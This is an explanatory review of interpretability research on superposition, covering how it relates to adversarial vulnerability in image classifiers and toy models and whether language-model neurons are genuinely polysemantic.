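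Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They also used a more conventional attack, which moves the input in the direction that increases the total error fastest. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. Vulnerability therefore depends on the pattern of overlaps as well as the number of features per dimension.

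The researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features were active, which also changed the inputs under attack. They argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect, because sparser inputs leave fewer outputs for an attack to change.

### Attacks on image classifiers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the later version of the study that compared feature angles between training runs, extended the test to classification. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and a linear network has to name the class with the most evidence. To make the network choose class B over class A, the best attack changes each piece of evidence in proportion to

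W_i · (w_B − w_A)

where w_A and w_B are the directions the network uses to read the two classes. It therefore changes evidence for unrelated classes too if their directions overlap with this difference.

A standard search for adversarial examples found attacks almost identical to the predicted ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the hidden layer had a dimension for every class, a thousand attempts produced no adversarial examples. An attack could still change the network's answer, but only by changing the correct answer as well.

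The theory also explains why an attack designed for one network often works on another. An attack should transfer if both networks arrange their features in the same way, and correlated inputs make this more likely. When networks were trained on uncorrelated inputs, 5% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 98% when the inputs were strongly correlated.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that makes a network classify a truck as a car also changes the scores for horse, ship and other classes. The overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well when the layer was narrow. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay had a similar effect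 without a narrow layer, because it concentrated the activations in fewer dimensions.

These correlations are limited evidence that superposition causes vulnerability. Any attack that moves the hidden vector towards the car direction will also raise the scores of classes whose directions overlap with it, whatever made the network vulnerable. The networks with two dimensions also classified poorly, with 59% accuracy compared with 89% for ten dimensions. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, even though the directions overlapped much less. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary for it.

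### Whether robust networks have less superposition

If interference makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, training them to resist those attacks should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis tested this by training toy models on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. These models represented fewer features per dimension than normally trained models at the same sparsity, and the overlaps between features were about half as large on average. The adversarially trained models were also often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

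In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop the features that small changes can easily corrupt. In the main test, 30 of the 100 features were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

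The result is clear, but the set-up almost guarantees it. The attack could change an input by 10% of the average input's length. When a tenth of the features are active, that is about 0.9, more than four times a weak feature's maximum value. The attack could therefore overwrite any weak feature, so representing weak features was of little use. Elimadi also chose the sparsity levels from the range where adversarial training has this effect.

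Gorton and Lewis studied a real network, the image classifier ResNet18, using versions that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they measured how accurately sparse autoencoders could reconstruct the activations. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But robust networks might concentrate their activations in fewer dimensions, which would make the activations easier to reconstruct even if the number of features per dimension stayed the same.

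They also found that a strong attack on an ordinary ResNet18 increased the number of active autoencoder directions in the last layer from 126 to 351. This is consistent with the attack working through many interfering features, but the autoencoder was trained on normal images and might need more directions to describe any unusual input. A weaker, one-step attack left the number almost unchanged at 128.

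Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce their estimate of superposition. They trained several kinds of image classifier on tasks with between two and ten classes. With two classes, the number of effective features often rose, sometimes doubling, while with ten it often fell, by up to 60%. Narrow networks lost features and wide ones gained them. In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features while later layers gained many.

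These results contradict the idea that networks become robust only by reducing superposition. They don't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result. Their networks had to distinguish 1,000 classes, and the pattern Bereska and colleagues found suggests that such a demanding task would lead a network to drop features. But reconstruction error and effective features are different measurements, and both depend on sparse autoencoders, so they might also give conflicting results for the same network.

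## Does superposition explain polysemantic neurons in language models?

Elhage and colleagues built the toy model to explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things. They proposed that a network has more features than neurons, so features have to share neurons. Since October 2026, several researchers have argued that unrelated features share neurons far less often in trained networks than most of the field had believed.

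### The case for superposition

The best-known evidence comes from InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also found a car feature that spreads over dog neurons in the next layer.

Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studied the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron from passages that activated it, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at every token. The explanation's score measured how closely these predictions followed the real activations. Only about 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7, where an explanation accounts for roughly half of the variation. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied the same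 year, a rater scored neurons for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0.

Low scores like these show that nobody had a good explanation for most neurons, but good explanations may still exist, and the scores may have a cause other than a shortage of neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition more directly in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They chose more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French, and trained linear classifiers to detect each one from the activations of only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a feature, the model has probably dedicated that neuron to it. If accuracy keeps rising as the classifier gets more neurons, the feature is spread across several neurons.

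In the early layers of the Pythia models, the researchers found features spread over small sets of polysemantic neurons. No single neuron reliably detected a phrase like "social security", but a few together did, though each also responded to many unrelated phrases. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single broader feature, such as French text.

Phrases are ideal for superposition because there are far more of them than neurons, each one is rare, and few end at the same token. One reason for doubt is that even a layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable, as Hänni and colleagues proved, and "social" followed by "security" is an AND. But reading an AND from a random layer takes many neurons, and these classifiers used only a few, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole result.

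### One concept with offshoots

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. The essay partly retracts earlier work by Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, started the OpenAI project, and is now at Goodfire.

Recursive generalization is the idea that a neuron learns one concept and then starts responding to related ones. One neuron detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. Under superposition, features would instead share a neuron because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related.

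Some neurons also look polysemantic because the observer has missed what their inputs have in common. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the essay's example of a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses encoded in base64 and on some Bengali text. When decoded, the addresses contained "pr" words too.

Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, like the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that it responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes inhibit it. Apart from the shape, a dobermann has much more in common with a cat than a pool table does,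 so these examples support the V-shape interpretation.

But a V shape can't be the whole explanation. The images that Olah and colleagues generated to excite the neuron contained fur and car parts, although a plain V should have been enough if the neuron detected only that shape. Cat legs aren't obviously V-shaped either. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. This could be counted as one feature or two.

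The essay also rejects the second InceptionV1 example. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car feature. InceptionV1 also has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, so a car can activate a "dog" neuron because of its pose, without superposition. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that shows a feature stored this way.

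The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining the network. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, but kept the size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. A lack of neurons therefore can't explain why the original ones were hard to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated ones.

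The basic toy model would not predict this, because its features are independent and no two of them form a sensible broader concept. The version with correlated features comes closer, since it merges a pair into their sum when it has too few dimensions to represent them separately. But it merges features because they occur together, and two kinds of car rarely appear in the same photograph. A network presumably groups them because they look alike and because later layers can use them in similar ways. Neither reason applies in the toy model, where each feature is a separate input with its own output.

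### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% are not comparable

Cammarata also re-examined language models with newer tools and found that most neurons have one main meaning. These are the figures people usually compare:

| | OpenAI study, 2023 | GPT-2 XL audit, 2026 | Qwen3-32B audit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Test | A short explanation predicts activations with a score above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
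| Share that passes | 1.7% | about 70% of 500 sampled | about 90% |

In the Qwen3-32B audit, another 7% or so of the poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls these results preliminary.

The first two figures describe the same network, so the neurons can't have changed between 2023 and 2026. Sampling error doesn't explain the difference, since it is only about four percentage points for a random sample of 500. The tools improved, but the test also changed, and as thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. A neuron with a single meaning fails the 2023 test if GPT-4 describes it badly or can't predict how strongly it fires. The 2026 test can pass a neuron that has one main meaning but also responds weakly to many unrelated things.

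The Qwen audit also counts something different, because it judges each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and treats each sign as a "pole". A GPT-2 neuron's activation function barely goes below zero. In newer models such as Qwen3, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, and only one of them passes through such a function, so the product can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

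This matters because the toy model's simplest form of superposition is the antipodal pair, two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension. If each pole is counted separately, a neuron that stores such a pair, firing positively for Hebrew and negatively for cooking, would count as two clean units. The 90% figure doesn't measure how often this happens, because it doesn't compare the two poles of a neuron.

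An average can also hide differences between layers. If a tenth of the poles in Qwen3-32B are mixed, they could fill the first six of its 64 layers. That would be consistent with what Gurnee and colleagues found in the early layers of Pythia. Cammarata notes that the share of clean neurons varies with depth.

### How loosely to define one meaning

The result also depends on how weak an activation one considers. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to people related to him and the hats his supporters wear. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines. Cammarata accepts that these choices affect the exact percentage, but thinks the percentage matters little and that it is more important to ask why things share a neuron.

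Looking only at strong activations can be misleading. Many neurons in Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network would seem monosemantic by that test, even though they also have small weights on other features.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the study with Gurnee, also thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. He considers several of its examples still polysemantic and called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture, IBTimes UK reports. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda is also concerned that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

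The essay's comments on thresholds partly answer the first objection. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper Goodfire published in November, answers it more fully. It focuses on what a neuron does in the network and treats the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. For each neuron, the paper traces which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then sorts its activations into groups called modes. This makes the definition less subjective. If "iy" and "do it yourself" reach a neuron by different routes, and later neurons use them differently, they count as different features even if one phrase could describe both.

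In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or a dominant mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also tested whether weak activations matter. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This is a good reason to concentrate on strong activations, and it makes the pattern in the absolute-value network less worrying. Nanda's concern about completeness remains, because a small average increase in loss can hide large effects on a few unusual inputs.

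AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy comparison, and a description can list several meanings, so high accuracy doesn't show that a neuron has only one. A harder test was to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. These predictions undid 73% as much of the damage from switching the neuron off as the best possible predictions could.

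All these tests use text that researchers already have, so a mode that never appears in that text won't appear in the neuron's description either. Yet researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour they had not yet seen, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

### Circuits and outputs

A circuit is the set of units in a network that performs a particular task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons were about as sparse as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. If each feature were spread over several polysemantic neurons, the neuron circuits should have needed many more units.

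Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP's output instead of its neurons' activations. This put neurons at a disadvantage, because the output has no privileged basis and there was little reason to expect a circuit to involve only a few of its coordinates. The new comparison still depends on the quality of the autoencoders. If an autoencoder splits one feature into many, its circuits contain more units than necessary, which makes neurons look better.

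In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the model's output as well as what activates them. They used a tool called the J-lens to interpret the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

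One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in a question about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron pushes the output toward "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. The neuron is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but superposition isn't needed to explain it, because both inputs call for the same output and so don't interfere.

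Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. In the toy network that stores ten features in five neurons, each feature has its own pair of neurons. Whenever a neuron fires, it raises the outputs of four features, and another neuron has to cancel the three false ones. If language models shared neurons in this way, most activations would add several unrelated concepts. The low figure is therefore better evidence against this kind of superposition than a count of neurons that seem to have one meaning. However, the figure depends on the J-lens, which may miss concepts it can't translate.

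Shone and Dunlap also examined factual knowledge, which seems to be spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons without any of them representing an arbitrary mixture of concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used individual neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

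### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

None of these studies directly tests the original toy model, because its hidden layer has no neurons. Its results on pentagons, interference and capacity concern a layer without a privileged basis, like the residual stream. The newer findings are relevant to the versions with a ReLU in the hidden layer. They also cast doubt on the inference that polysemantic neurons in real networks have the same cause as those in the toy models.

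Superposition implies polysemanticity, so an MLP whose neurons each had only one meaning could not be in superposition. The residual stream could still be in superposition, because it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it.

The case for superposition in the residual stream would be even stronger if each neuron had a single meaning. The first six layers of GPT-2 small have 18,432 neurons. If even a tenth of their meanings were distinct, the neurons would write more than 1,800 features to a stream with 768 dimensions, so the directions of those features would have to overlap. If many of the neurons are polysemantic, we can't tell how many distinct features they write.

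Neurons that each respond to a single feature can also read from a layer with more features than dimensions, as they did in Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger's toy networks. Those networks had more neurons than features, so each feature could have its own neuron. Large language models may have mostly single-feature neurons for the same reason, while their residual streams still have fewer dimensions than features.

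The measured sparsity of neurons raises a problem. Suppose that 7.8% of neurons matter at each token in GPT-2 small, the share that Tigges and colleagues kept in a different model. About 240 neurons would then be active in each layer. If they were equally strong and wrote to the residual stream in random directions, the typical interference on a reading of 1 would be √(240/768), or about 0.56, which is too much for a simple threshold to remove. Over six layers, about 1,440 neurons would be active, almost twice the stream's 768 dimensions. No linear readout could then recover all their values, even if the active neurons were known.

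The later layers of such a model can't read each earlier neuron separately. They may read sums of many related neurons' outputs, as when several neurons support the same fact. Some outputs may matter only to the next layer, and a few strong activations may dominate the rest. Any of these would mean the stream contains fewer separate features than the number of neurons suggests. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

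Unlike the rest of the network, researchers can record each neuron's activation before it enters the residual stream. If the neurons are monosemantic, these recordings show which features the neurons have written, without the need for a sparse autoencoder. Attention heads also write to the stream, but they have no neurons to record. The recordings also don't show which connections between neurons are useful and which are interference weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) points out that even a perfect set of features would have interference weights, because the features would still communicate through the narrow stream.

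In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Such connections are probably interference, and they would remain even if every neuron had a single meaning. Turner and colleagues later trained a much smaller, one-layer transformer to study them. They scored each connection by how much it changes the model's output and by whether the change helps.
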